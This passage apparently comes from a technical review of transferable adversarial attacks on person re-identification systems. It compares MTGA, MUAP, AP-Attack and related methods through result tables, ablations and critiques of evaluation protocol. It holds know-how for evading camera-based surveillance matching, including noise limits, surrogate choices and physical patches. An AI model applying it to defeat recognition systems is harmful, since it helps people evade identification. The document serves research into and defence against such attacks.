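| Cross-model, dataset and test | 43.7 | 38.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

With both model and dataset changed, MTGA's lead over the mis-ranking attack shrinks from 26 points to 10.5. The best competing pooled attacks reach 62.0% in that setting and 43.7% when the test domain also changes, 7.6 points behind MTGA in both cases. In the cross-model setting, MTGA leads the pooled mis-ranking attack by only three points.

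Pooling resources doesn't always make an attack stronger. It lowered MUAP's mDR in the hardest setting from 40.0% to 38.0%. It raised MetaAttack's mDR across models and datasets from 22.3% to 46.9%, but made the attack less effective against IDE on Market-1501, where the remaining mAP rose from 4.2 to 20.2. It may be hard to fit one fixed pattern to three very different surrogates, whereas a generator can adapt its noise to each image.

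The pooled versions also allow a fairer comparison of objectives than the original attacks did, because feature pushing, the mis-ranking loss and MUAP's AP loss with its smoothness penalty now use the same surrogates and images. The two generators are almost level in the cross-model setting (85.5% and 85.2%), and feature pushing is about five points ahead when the dataset changes too. MUAP does best in the cross-dataset setting. No objective is best in every setting, and feature pushing, which ignores the ranking, is competitive with the two losses that use it.

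### What each part of MTGA adds

Bian and colleagues added MTGA's components one at a time and measured the mDR across models and datasets.

| Version | Average remaining mAP | mDR |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-pushing generator, one surrogate, one dataset | 45.8 | 40.2% |
| With task sampling | 27.2 | 64.5% |
| With random erasing as well | 25.5 | 66.7% |
| With normalisation mixing as well | 23.3 | 69.6% |

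The step that introduces task sampling accounts for 24 of the 29 points, but it adds two more surrogates, two more datasets and meta-learning at once. The pooled version of MTGA, which has the extra surrogates and datasets but no meta-learning, reaches an mDR of 64.0%, only half a point below the version with task sampling. Most of the improvement in that step is therefore available without meta-learning.

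Bian and colleagues don't say whether the pooled version also includes random erasing and normalisation mixing, so it is unclear how much meta-learning adds. If the pooled version includes them, the fair comparison is with the full MTGA, and meta-learning adds 5.6 points. If it doesn't, the fair comparison is with the version that has only task sampling. Meta-learning would then add almost nothing by itself, and erasing and mixing would account for nearly all of MTGA's lead over pooled training.

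They also compared MTGA with three classifier attacks that combine several surrogates, giving every attack the same three networks and no extra datasets. On average, the eight targets classified 26.2% of the training pictures correctly after MTGA, and about 54% after each of the others. This comparison does not isolate the effect of meta-learning either, because the other attacks use classification losses and compute the noise separately for each picture.

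The evidence for meta-learning is therefore stronger for MetaAttack than for MTGA. Yang and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only the training scheme, and the mAP remaining after the attack fell by about half. But their baseline used a single surrogate and transferred only to a network with the same architecture. Meta-learning may matter less when the pooled training already includes three different networks.

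MTGA took 11.2 hours to train, compared with 4.0 for the single-surrogate baseline. Once trained, both generators need the same amount of computation per query.

### Why MUAP scores lower in the retest

In the tests by Ding and colleagues, smooth universal noise from MSMT17 cut the mAP of other architectures on Market-1501 by an average of 83%. In the retest, MUAP reached only 48.1% across models and datasets. The retest used a lower noise limit (8 instead of 10), DukeMTMC instead of MSMT17 as the source, and more varied targets, including two transformers.

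Excluding the two transformers raises MUAP's mDR in the retest from 48% to 55%, so they explain only a small part of the gap. The two papers agree much better when the dataset stays the same. On DukeMTMC, MUAP removed 77% of the average mAP of the six convolutional targets in the retest. In the original tests, noise from a ResNet-50 removed an average of 75% on other architectures. The lower noise limit therefore did not make the attack look weaker in that setting.

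The source dataset is the most likely cause of the remaining gap. MSMT17 is more varied than DukeMTMC, which should make noise computed on it less dependent on any one place. The pooled version of MUAP, which also trained on MSMT17 and CUHK03, removed 68% from the same six targets on Market-1501. However, it also used two more surrogates, so this does not prove that the data made the difference. This could be tested directly by computing MUAP's noise on the IDE surrogate with MSMT17 as the source and keeping the rest of the retest unchanged.

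The noise limit has a much larger effect on the mis-ranking attack. When Yang and colleagues tested transfer from DukeMTMC to Market-1501, raising ε from 8 to 16 lowered the remaining mAP from 28.2 to 10.3 on IDE and from 48.1 to 11.5 on PCB. The attack was therefore much weaker in the retest at ε = 8 than in the results Wang and colleagues reported at ε = 16.

### Transformers and other newer networks

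The transformers were the hardest targets when both model and dataset changed. MTGA reduced TransReID's mAP on Market-1501 from 86.6 to 37.9 and PAT's from 78.4 to 40.5, drop rates of 56% and 48%. On the six convolutional targets, the drop rates ranged from 65% for AlignedReID to 88% for MuDeep. The convolutional targets that shared the surrogates' ResNet backbone were not the easiest to attack. LSRO, which has a DenseNet backbone, lost 82% of its mAP.

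Transformers were resistant only in some settings. When the targets were trained on DukeMTMC, like the surrogates, TransReID fell from 79.6 to 13.8 and PAT from 70.6 to 19.9. The ViT surrogate used to train the attack was probably closely related to TransReID, since Bian and colleagues cite the paper that introduced TransReID as the surrogate's source.

Including a transformer among the surrogates seems to help. TransReID's mAP on Market-1501 was 68.4 under the baseline attack, which used only IDE as a surrogate, and 44.4 under task sampling with all three surrogates. Giving the mis-ranking attack the same surrogates and datasets lowered the mAP from 65.2 to 47.6. The additional datasets could account for part of both drops, because neither experiment added the ViT alone.

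Bian and colleagues also attacked three systems of other kinds. PASS learns from unlabelled pictures before its re-id training, PGFA uses additional features to handle partly hidden people, and CLIP-ReID builds on the image-text model CLIP. PASS and CLIP-ReID were trained on Market-1501, and PGFA on a version of DukeMTMC with many partly hidden people.

| Target | Clean mAP | mAP after MTGA | Drop rate | Clean Rank-1 | Rank-1 after MTGA |
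|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 92.2 | 15.9 | 83% | 96.3 | 16.4 |
| PGFA | 37.3 | 5.4 | 86% | 51.4 | 6.5 |
| CLIP-ReID | 89.6 | 46.8 | 48% | 95.5 | 53.7 |

PASS has the highest clean score of any target in the paper but lost most of its mAP, so strong re-id performance does not guarantee resistance to attack. CLIP-ReID kept just over half of its mAP, and more than half of its queries still returned a match first. Its training with captions may have given it features that the three surrogates lack, but one network is not enough to establish that. There are no results for the mis-ranking attack or MUAP on these three systems, so it is unclear whether MTGA's training was responsible for the damage or whether any reasonably strong generator would have done about as much.

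## Using image-text models to choose which features to disrupt

MTGA gets much of its transfer from training on several re-id networks and datasets. An attacker can instead look for a surrogate with features general enough that many target networks are likely to share them. Models trained to match pictures with text are obvious candidates, especially in re-id, because clothes, hair and bags are easy to describe in words and re-id networks have to recognise them.

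### What captions teach an image network

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which place pictures and sentences in the same embedding space. It learned from 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, with image embeddings vₙ and text embeddings tₙ, the loss on the image side is

−(1/N) Σₙ log [ exp(sim(vₙ, tₙ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(vₙ, tᵢ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. With τ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.87 and the picture's loss is 0.14. Training lowers the loss by moving the picture closer to its own caption and away from the others. A second loss does the same for each caption.

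One caption can fit photographs from many cameras, so training an image-text model favours features those photographs share. If re-id networks also rely on these features, noise that disrupts them should transfer. This is plausible but not certain, because a re-id network also has to distinguish between people who fit the same caption.

### PDCL-Attack

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to classifiers. Their PDCL-Attack first learns 16 artificial words that, placed before a class name, help CLIP recognise ImageNet pictures. It then trains a generator with two losses. One pushes the perturbed picture's features away from the clean ones in a middle layer of a VGG-16. The other uses CLIP:

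‖c′ − t_far‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖c′ − t‖)²

Here c′ is CLIP's embedding of the perturbed picture, t is the text embedding of its true class, and t_far is the least similar text embedding among 16 randomly chosen classes. The first term pulls the picture towards an unrelated description, and the second pushes it away from the correct one until their embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, an angle of 60° for embeddings of length 1.

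At ε = 10, the VGG-16 loss alone reduced the average accuracy of classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft from about 91% to 51.1%. Adding the CLIP loss reduced it to 46.7% with an ordinary phrase ("a photo of a" and the class name) and to 43.9% with the learned words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, may help the noise transfer to other transformers. They did not test that encoder without the text, so the experiment cannot separate the encoder's effect from the text's.

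PDCL-Attack also needs a name for each class, but re-id datasets identify people only by number. To retest it on re-id, the testers instead used prompts that CLIP-ReID had learned for each person.

### AP-Attack: describing a pedestrian with five tokens

All person re-identification images show people, so one sentence with blanks for the details can describe any of them. In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AP-Attack around such a sentence, with blanks for upper-body clothes, lower-body clothes, hairstyle, shoes and carried items.

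A text encoder turns each word into a vector, called a token, before processing the sentence. Textual inversion fills a blank in the sentence with a learned vector that need not correspond to any real word. AP-Attack first trains five small networks to produce these vectors from a picture.

1. The image encoder turns a clean picture into an embedding v.
2. Each small network fᵢ turns v into one token, Sᵢ = fᵢ(v).
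3. The five tokens go into the blanks, and the text encoder turns the completed sentence into an embedding.
4. A contrastive loss like CLIP's trains the small networks to bring this sentence embedding close to pictures of the same person and away from pictures of others. Both encoders stay fixed.

The loss in step 4 needs a minus sign that is missing from the printed formula.

The contrastive loss evaluates only the complete sentence. The wording around a blank encourages the shoe token to describe shoes, but the token can also carry other information that helps identify the person. Bian and colleagues checked the tokens by comparing them with word lists from ChatGPT. In the examples they show, the closest words describe the person correctly, and the attack changes most of those words. They do not report how often this happens across a whole dataset.

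### Pushing the picture away from its attributes

In the second stage, AP-Attack trains a generator of the same design as the mis-ranking attack's. The five small networks, now fixed, compute tokens S′ᵢ for the perturbed picture. The loss for each attribute is

max(0, ‖S′ᵢ − Sᵢ_far‖ − ‖S′ᵢ − Sᵢ‖ + α)

where Sᵢ is the clean picture's token, Sᵢ_far is the least similar token for that attribute in the batch, and α is a margin.

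Suppose the query shows someone in a white shirt, and the least similar upper-body token comes from someone in a black coat. Early in training, the perturbed token is 0.1 from the white shirt and 1.2 from the black coat, so with a margin of 0.3 the loss is 1.4. If the noise moves the token to a distance of 0.7 from both, the loss falls to 0.3. It reaches zero only when the token is at least 0.3 closer to the black coat than to the white shirt.

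The full objective adds the losses for the five attributes to a loss of the same form on the surrogate's embeddings. It resembles the mis-ranking loss, but it moves the picture away from its own clean features rather than from other pictures of the same person. This stage therefore needs no identity labels, although training the five small networks does require them.

The second stage does not use the text encoder. The tokens come directly from the image embedding, so language affects the noise only through what the small networks learned earlier and through any effect it had on the image encoder's training.

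### Results by transfer setting

The surrogate is IDE, the plain ResNet-50 re-id network. The image and text encoders come from CLIP-ReID, whose image encoder is a vision transformer. IDE and CLIP-ReID were both trained on DukeMTMC, which is also the only dataset used to train the attack. The noise limit is 8. The table compares AP-Attack with the strongest competing method in each setting.

| Setting | Clean mAP | mAP after AP-Attack | mDR | Best rival's mDR |
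|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | 56.6 | 5.7 | 89.9% | 93.5% (MetaAttack) |
| Cross-model | 65.0 | 6.9 | 89.4% | 73.1% (mis-ranking) |
| Cross-model and dataset | 76.7 | 21.2 | 72.4% | 49.5% (PDCL-Attack) |

The cross-dataset targets are IDE networks trained on MSMT17, Market-1501 and CUHK03. MetaAttack's universal noise is stronger against these networks, as expected of noise specialised for the surrogate's architecture. AP-Attack is stronger when the architecture changes. The next table lists its drop rate on each of the eight other architectures.

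| Target | Trained and tested on DukeMTMC | Trained and tested on Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| BoT | 92% | 74% |
| LSRO | 96% | 86% |
| MuDeep | 84% | 88% |
| AlignedReID | 91% | 70% |
| MGN | 94% | 73% |
| HACNN | 92% | 86% |
| TransReID | 87% | 56% |
| PAT | 79% | 55% |

The two transformers, TransReID and PAT, again resist best when the dataset also changes. AP-Attack lowers TransReID's mAP on Market-1501 to 38.0, almost the same as MTGA's 37.9, so using CLIP's extensively pre-trained image encoder brought no progress on this target, even though that encoder is also a transformer. AP-Attack was more effective against PAT, lowering its mAP to 35.4, compared with 40.5 under MTGA.

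AP-Attack also works when objects partly hide the people in the queries. On a version of DukeMTMC with such queries, its cross-model mDR was 81.1%, compared with 72.2% for the mis-ranking attack and 61.0% for PDCL-Attack. Bian and colleagues explain that the attack uses attributes only during training, so they don't all need to be visible when the finished generator is used.

### What the rivals had to work with

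As in the tests of MTGA, Bian and colleagues retrained every rival attack on DukeMTMC with IDE as the surrogate. AP-Attack also used a second surrogate, which had a different architecture and benefited from CLIP's training on 400 million pictures. PDCL-Attack was the only rival that used an image-text model. The mis-ranking attack and MUAP might also have improved with access to the CLIP-ReID encoder.

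The comparison leaves out MTGA, an earlier attack from the same group, which had an mDR of 69.6% across models and datasets at the same noise limit and on the same eight architectures. AP-Attack's lead over MTGA is 2.8 points in that setting, far less than the 22.9-point lead over PDCL-Attack reported in the abstract, and only 1.2 points in the cross-model setting. However, MTGA used three re-id surrogates and three datasets, while AP-Attack needed no pedestrian images from outside DukeMTMC to train its generator. The CLIP-ReID encoder seems to be a good substitute for the extra networks and data.

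Some of AP-Attack's remaining lead may come from choosing the sentence template by its test results. Bian and colleagues tried six templates, which gave mDRs from 69.2% to 72.4%, and used the best one in the main tests. All six describe roughly the same five attributes, so rewording alone changes the result by about as much as AP-Attack's lead over MTGA.

AP-Attack also lowered the mAP of three other kinds of re-id system, to 12.1 for PASS, 4.2 for PGFA and 32.7 for CLIP-ReID. MTGA had left CLIP-ReID with 46.8, but the comparison is unequal because AP-Attack used CLIP-ReID as a surrogate, while the architecture was unfamiliar to MTGA. AP-Attack's CLIP-ReID result therefore measures transfer across datasets, from a surrogate trained on DukeMTMC to a target trained on Market-1501. It is not evidence that attribute tokens help against foundation models in general.

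### Pictures from outside the benchmarks

For a simulated real-world test, Bian and colleagues collected pictures of 50 pedestrians in everyday settings and added them to Market-1501. AP-Attack reduced the mAP of a BoT network from 74.7 to 32.4, a 57% drop. On the ordinary Market-1501 test, the mAP of the same kind of network fell by 74%.

The result suggests that the noise still works on pictures that do not come from a standard collection. It is weaker evidence about attacks on a working surveillance system, because the attacker changed digital pictures directly and the noise did not have to survive printing, a camera lens or a change of viewing angle. Bian and colleagues also report no results for random noise or another attack on these 50 people.

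The generator took 8.9 milliseconds per picture on a modest graphics card and 90.3 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The processor can therefore handle about 11 pictures a second, enough for one pedestrian in a slow video stream but not for a stream of 30 frames a second. On either device, the attacker has to intercept the pictures before the re-id system receives them.

Someone without access to the video would need a physical pattern, such as a patch on clothing. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) uses a pre-trained latent diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make adversarial patches look natural. The patches reduced a re-id model's mAP to below 1% and, according to the paper, transferred well to other models and datasets. A patch can change a small area strongly, so this score is not comparable with one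 from an attack that can change each pixel by at most 8. The paper lists physical deployment as future work.

AP-Attack has trouble with clothes with a distinctive texture. In the failures Bian and colleagues show, the wrong people at the top of the ranking wear clothes with a texture like the query's but in a different colour. The noise seems to alter the network's recognition of colour more easily than its recognition of texture.

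### Infrared pictures

An attack that depends on colour would transfer less well to infrared cameras, whose pictures are typically greyscale. Re-id systems for dark places may have to match infrared pictures with colour ones, or combine several types of image. One attack designed for all of these systems reached mean mAP drop rates of 24.4% to 62.7%, depending on the test. AP-Attack reached 72.4% on colour pictures, but the targets and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

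### When the query is a sentence

Some re-id systems search with a written description, such as a witness's account, instead of a picture. *R2TUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacks these systems by perturbing the gallery pictures. The text query stays the same, which gives the attacker the usual advantage of a gallery attack.

The R2TUA generator takes a picture and a false description and learns to create noise that moves the picture away from its true description and closer to the false one. An untargeted test measures whether searches with the true description fail, and a targeted test measures whether searches with the false description return the altered picture.

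The transfer test in *R2TUA* uses two text-based re-id models, APTM as the surrogate and RaSa as the target, on the CUHK-PEDES dataset. Noise from the generator trained on APTM reduced RaSa's Rank-1 from 75.82% to 21.82%, a drop rate of 71%. When the generator was trained on RaSa, Rank-1 fell to 0.11%. The targeted attack lost much more of its effect in transfer, with a rank-1 success rate of 89.43% when RaSa was the surrogate and 24.76% when APTM was.

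For the transfer test, Wang, Lu and colleagues attacked a version of RaSa that they had retrained on pictures with added random noise. This version may have been more resistant than the one in the white-box test. Even so, the weak transfer of the targeted attack agrees with experiments on landmark images by Tolias and colleagues, whose attempts to steer a query to one particular building failed on a network that had not been used to create the attack.

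Like the mis-ranking attack, R2TUA caused errors in a Baidu service that lists a pedestrian's attributes. In the paper's example, the service got the lower-body clothing wrong at ε = 8 and also the person's gender at ε = 16. Again, the paper reports no success rate for this test.

### Language guidance or a better surrogate?

AP-Attack's ablation gives the clearest evidence on whether language itself improves transfer. Each row below shows how adding a different CLIP-ReID loss to the same IDE baseline affects transfer across models and datasets.

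| Features used in the loss | Remaining mAP | mDR |
|---|---|---|
| IDE only | 45.8 | 40.3% |
| IDE and CLIP-ReID image embedding | 27.9 | 63.6% |
| IDE and embedding of the whole sentence | 25.9 | 66.2% |
| IDE and five attribute tokens | 21.2 | 72.4% |

Most of the 32-point gain comes from the second surrogate, because adding its image embedding, which needs no sentence or attributes, accounts for 23 points. Using the whole sentence instead of the image embedding adds less than three more points, while using the attribute tokens instead adds nearly nine.

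The remaining mAP of 45.8 in the IDE row is the same as for MTGA's single-surrogate baseline, whose objective only pushes. Either adding the pull made no difference, or both papers report the same experiment. There is no sign that the form of the loss explains AP-Attack's success.

The nine-point gain from the attributes is harder to interpret. Bian and colleagues found that two attributes alone gave an mDR of 60.8%, less than the plain image embedding. Four gave 64.4% or 67.2%, depending on which one was missing, and all five gave 72.4%. They conclude that every attribute contributes, but the objective adds the attribute losses without dividing by their number, so using more attributes also gives the CLIP-ReID features more weight relative to IDE. A control could train five small networks with a sentence that names no attributes. If the resulting noise transferred equally well, the benefit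 would come from several views of the same embedding or from the greater weight, rather than from the descriptions.

The ablation also cannot rule out an indirect benefit from language, because CLIP's image encoder was trained with captions. The encoder differs from IDE in architecture, amount of pre-training and training objective, any of which could make it a useful second surrogate. MTGA without meta-learning reached an mDR of 64.0% with its ordinary re-id surrogates, almost the same as the 63.6% from IDE and the CLIP-ReID image embedding. An attacker can therefore get this much transfer without captions, though with more pedestrian data.

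Attacks on classifiers have also transferred well from surrogates trained without text. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to disrupt features of DINO and MAE, two vision transformers that learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. DINO learns to give different views of a picture similar embeddings, which favours overall shape, while MAE learns to fill in missing patches, which favours local texture.

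At ε = 10, the generator fooled twelve other classifiers an average of 65% of the time with DINO alone, 66% with MAE alone and 79% with both. BIA, an earlier feature-pushing attack, reached only 26% with a transformer trained on class labels. But CDA, which uses a classification loss, reached 76% with the same transformer, more than either DINO or MAE alone. Self-supervised features therefore help but are not necessary, and combining two different surrogates again raised the fooling rate considerably. Wu and colleagues did not compare their attack with one that uses CLIP or test it on re-id.

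Attacks can also transfer well when they combine several surrogates that were not trained on captions. In ImageNet tests by Peng and colleagues, ResPA fooled eight classifiers in an average of 64.6% of cases when its only surrogate was Inception-v3, one such model. With three other convolutional networks as surrogates, it fooled the five remaining classifiers, two of them transformers, in about 94% of cases.

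*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP as its only surrogate to create universal noise that steers images towards a chosen result. *X-Transfer Attacks* instead selects suitable encoders at each step from a collection of CLIP-type models, and its universal noise transfers better as the collection grows. One encoder evidently does not capture every weakness that the others share, even when all of them were trained on images and text.

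For re-id, the missing experiment would replace AP-Attack's CLIP-ReID image encoder with a transformer of the same size that was pre-trained without captions, then train it on DukeMTMC in the same way. Comparing the two encoders without attribute tokens would show how much CLIP's pre-training contributes. So far, the evidence suggests that most of the gain comes from adding a different surrogate. The attribute descriptions seem to contribute less, and the evidence for their contribution is weaker.

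## How the gallery, the noise limit and image processing alter the measured drop

The better attacks on re-id often differ by only a few points of mDR. Changing the gallery, score or noise limit can alter the measured drop by much more, even with the same attack and target network.

### One embedding in several galleries

Ding and colleagues point out that a re-id system's output depends on the gallery as well as the query. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the gallery holds one match and N non-matches, and a share p of the non-matches rank ahead of the match. The match is then at rank 1 + pN, so

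AP = 1/(1 + pN)

Now suppose noise on the query raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand.

| Non-matches in the gallery | AP before | AP after | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 0.167 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 99.8% |

The embedding moves identically in all three rows. Increasing the non-matches from 5,000 to a million raises the drop rate, but the loss in AP shrinks from 0.83 to 0.50 because the larger gallery has already halved the clean score. An attack can therefore look stronger or weaker in a large gallery, depending on whether the paper reports a drop rate or a loss in points.

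The formula treats pN as a fixed number of pictures, but a value such as 0.005 can only be an average over many queries. If each non-match independently has a chance p of ranking ahead, the average AP is close to (1 − e^(−pN))/(pN). The drop rates for the two larger galleries are then 80% and 99.8%, so the conclusion holds.

A more important assumption is that p stays the same as the gallery grows, which is reasonable if the new pictures resemble the old ones. Street scenes without landmarks might rarely come near a query of a cathedral, in which case adding a million of them would have less effect than the table suggests. But the noise could also push the query towards such pictures, which would increase their effect.

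The landmark scores that Li and colleagues report come from galleries of a few thousand pictures, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a search engine with millions. An evaluator could test the effect of gallery size directly by computing each perturbed query's embedding once, then ranking the gallery with and without the million distractors for Revisited Oxford and Paris.

### The lowest possible mAP

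Even a completely reversed ranking has an AP above zero, such as the 0.276 for three matches in a gallery of eight. With m matches among n pictures, the minimum is

(1/m) Σ i/(n − m + i), for i from 1 to m

A query's average precision is lowest when all its matches are ranked last. For m matches in a large gallery of n pictures, that minimum is roughly (m + 1)/(2n). Market-1501 has about 15 matches per query and 19,700 gallery pictures, so its lowest possible mAP is about 0.04%. A random ranking would give about 0.12%.

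The opposite-direction attack by Zheng and colleagues reduced mAP on Market-1501 to 0.72% at ε = 16, a drop rate of 99%. This is still several times the mAP of a shuffled gallery. A few queries that the attack barely affected could account for most of the remaining mAP, since just under 0.7% of queries still returned a match first.

The minimum mAP matters more when each query has many matches. In the bird test, with about 58 matches per query among 5,900 pictures, the lowest possible mAP is 0.5%, and a shuffled gallery would score about 1.1%. The attack's drop rate was 91% on birds and 99% on Market-1501, but most of that difference comes from treating a score of zero as complete failure. If complete failure instead means the score of a shuffled gallery, the attack achieved 97% of the possible drop on birds and 99% on Market-1501.

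### Drop rates from low clean scores

A drop rate also doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. Bian and colleagues tested MTGA with DukeMTMC queries on target models trained on Market-1501. It reduced MuDeep's mAP from 4.5 to 1.9, a 58% drop, and PAT's from 44.6 to 23.6, a 47% drop. These rates make MuDeep look more vulnerable, although it lost only 2.6 points compared with PAT's 21 and was almost useless before the attack.

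Bian and colleagues average mAP across targets before computing the drop rate, so targets with low clean mAP, like MuDeep, hardly affect their mDR. In this test, the two transformers, TransReID and PAT, account for half of the eight targets' total clean mAP, and MuDeep accounts for less than 3%. Weighting the eight networks equally raises the mis-ranking attack's mDR from 37.0% to 43.0%, because the attack did comparatively little harm to the transformers. MTGA's mDR rises less, from 59.7% to 62.9%.

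Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. To see how an attack affects a working system, a reader needs each target's clean and perturbed scores.

### When Rank-1 and mAP disagree

Rank-1 depends only on the first result, so it can order attacks differently from mAP. Zheng and colleagues got these results for two class-label attacks on Market-1501 at ε = 8.

| Attack | Remaining Rank-1 | Remaining mAP |
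|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 28.12 | 18.60 |
| Least-likely class | 29.90 | 17.93 |

The basic iterative method is stronger by Rank-1, but the least-likely-class method is stronger by mAP. The two scores also disagree in one of Ding and colleagues' transfer tests, which moved universal noise from ResNet-50 to ShuffleNet on DukeMTMC. The class loss had the higher drop rate in mAP (30.96% against 30.31%), but the AP loss had the higher one in Rank-1 (23.55% against 22.66%). These gaps are small, and a claim that one loss transfers better should not rest on either score alone.

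Weak attacks usually cause a smaller percentage drop in Rank-1 than in mAP. Noise trained on VGG-16 with the AP loss removed 14% of SENet154's mAP on Market-1501 but only 8% of its Rank-1. Most queries probably have one easy match that stays first while the harder matches fall in the ranking. When retrieval fails almost completely, the percentage drop is often larger for Rank-1, because Rank-1 can fall to zero and mAP cannot. On ShuffleNet itself, smooth noise removed 99.97% of Rank-1 and 98.86% of mAP.

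### Noise limits of 16, 10 and 8

The original tests mostly used ε = 16 for the mis-ranking attack, ε = 10 for MUAP and ε = 8 for MTGA. No fixed factor converts results from one limit to another. The table shows mAP drop rates for the opposite-direction attack, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' scores.

| Noise limit | ResNet-50, Market-1501 | Part-based network, Market-1501 | ResNet-50, birds |
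|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 12% | 11% |
| 4 | 46% | 21% | 39% |
| 8 | 89% | 47% | 76% |
| 12 | 97% | 63% | 87% |
| 16 | 99% | 72% | 91% |

Raising the limit from ε = 8 to ε = 16 adds ten points to the mAP drop on the ResNet-50 and 25 on the part-based network. At ε = 8, the ResNet-50 has little mAP left to lose, while the part-based network still has more than half. The part-based network looks slightly more vulnerable than the ResNet-50 at ε = 2 but far more resistant at ε = 4. Results at a single limit can therefore give the wrong impression of which target is weaker, and a curve over several limits is much more informative.

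These are white-box results, and the limit may affect transferred noise differently. Bian and colleagues tried several limits in their transfer tests and found that more noise generally transferred better. They chose a limit of 8 to keep the noise hard to see.

Two attacks with the same noise limit can change a picture by very different amounts, because the limit only caps the change to each pixel. Bian and colleagues compared clean and perturbed DukeMTMC pictures at ε = 8 using SSIM, the single-scale form of MS-SSIM, on which identical pictures also score 1. The mis-ranking attack scored 0.951, MUAP 0.948, MTGA 0.935 and MetaAttack 0.838. MetaAttack altered the pictures most by this measure, yet it transferred worst to other architectures. MTGA's advantage over MUAP and the mis-ranking attack came with slightly more visible change.

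SSIM may understate how visible smooth noise is. It compares images in small windows, so a gradual change in brightness or colour can leave the structure in each window almost intact, even though a person might notice it. A test with human observers would be a better check of how visible MUAP's noise is.

### How much harm random noise does

A high drop rate at a high noise limit may be due in good part to the mere presence of noise. Wang and colleagues tested random noise on AlignedReID (clean mAP 79.1) at ε = 40, placing two kinds of noise either at random positions or at the positions their mis-ranking attack had selected.

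| Noise | mAP, random positions | mAP, selected positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.1 | 65.3 |
| Uniform | 40.1 | 39.2 |
| Mis-ranking attack | | 30.7 |

The attack must have changed only part of the picture here, since the attack's own noise on the whole picture left an mAP of 0.2 at this limit. Its drop rate is 61%, but uniform random noise at the same positions reaches 50%, so the attack removed only 22% of the mAP that remained under random noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method finds sensitive positions, because random noise does more harm there. This is weak support, since the difference is under three points of mAP for Gaussian noise and under one for uniform noise.

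The type of noise used as a control also matters. In this test, Gaussian noise did almost no harm, but uniform noise with the same limit did more. Most Gaussian values probably lay well below the limit, while uniform values were spread evenly up to it. A fair control should match the attack's average strength and smoothness as well as its limit. Every transfer table would be more useful with a row for such noise, tested on the same targets.

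### Repeated runs and uncertainty

Revisited Oxford and Revisited Paris have only 70 queries each, and Tolias and colleagues used only 50 from each of the Holidays and Copydays collections to keep their tests to a reasonable size. If AP varies between queries with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% range for mAP is about ±7 points with 70 queries, about ±8 with 50, and about ±1 with Market-1501's 3,368.

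Differences between two attacks on the same queries are more certain than this, since a hard query tends to be hard under both. But several queries show the same building, so they are not independent. Resampling whole landmarks, or whole people in re-id, and recomputing the drop rate each time would give a suitable uncertainty range. Li and colleagues' gains of one to four points from list-wise over pair-wise noise are small enough to need this check.

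Resampling queries does not capture the variation between training runs. A generator trained twice from different random starting weights will produce different noise, and one run may transfer better than the other. Bian and colleagues report one score per target without a range, so the smaller differences in their ablation are hard to judge. Random erasing, which added 2.2 points to MTGA's mDR, strengthened the attack on five of the eight targets, made no difference on one and weakened it slightly on two. Normalisation mixing, which added 2.9 points, strengthened the attack on all eight.

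All eight scores improved, but they come from the same generator, and one lucky training run could make it better against every target at once. Training each version about five times and reporting the range would show whether a gain of two or three points is real.

### Faults in transfer tests on classifiers

Many of these problems also arise in classification research. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and retested them in a common framework. They usually computed the noise on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16, then tested 1,000 perturbed ImageNet-type images on seven other classifiers and five defences.

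Some methods failed to beat older baselines. The standard technique of adding momentum to the basic iterative attack fooled the models, including the surrogate, in 38.3% of cases on average. Three other variants of the gradient step, I-FGS²M, VA-I-FGSM and AI-FGTM, reached 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3%. Wang, Ge and colleagues think such results suggest that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

They list four common faults in protocol:

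- Papers compare attacks of different kinds, such as a new loss with a new way of transforming pictures, although an attacker could combine the two.
- They use old model weights. Newer weights for the ResNet family come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.
- They test noise as unrounded decimal values, while a real attacker usually has to save the picture as a file.
- They don't report the extra computation, although many recent attacks gain their strength by averaging gradients over many copies of a picture.

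Their tests used classifiers, so the success rates do not apply to retrieval, which does not predict a class. The faults in protocol could affect retrieval tests just as easily. The first fault applies to the comparison of MUAP with competing methods that presumably lacked its smoothness penalty.

Rounding to whole pixel values changes each value by at most 0.5. This should hardly affect an attack at ε = 16, but it could matter at ε = 1. The file format can matter more. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving pictures as PNG or JPG, but PNG keeps every pixel value, while JPG compression discards some of the detail that makes up the noise.

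### Compression, randomisation and adversarial training

Bian and colleagues measured the effects of JPEG compression, randomisation and adversarial training as defences. They used MTGA noise at ε = 8 to attack a BoT network trained on Market-1501. JPEG compression, at a rate of 60%, mainly removes fine detail. Randomisation usually means resizing and padding each picture at random before the network receives it. The adversarially trained network learned from perturbed pictures. The table shows mAP, and the scores for the undefended BoT network come from their main transfer test.

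| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Randomisation | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| MetaAttack | 26.3 | 57.9 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Mis-ranking | 46.3 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
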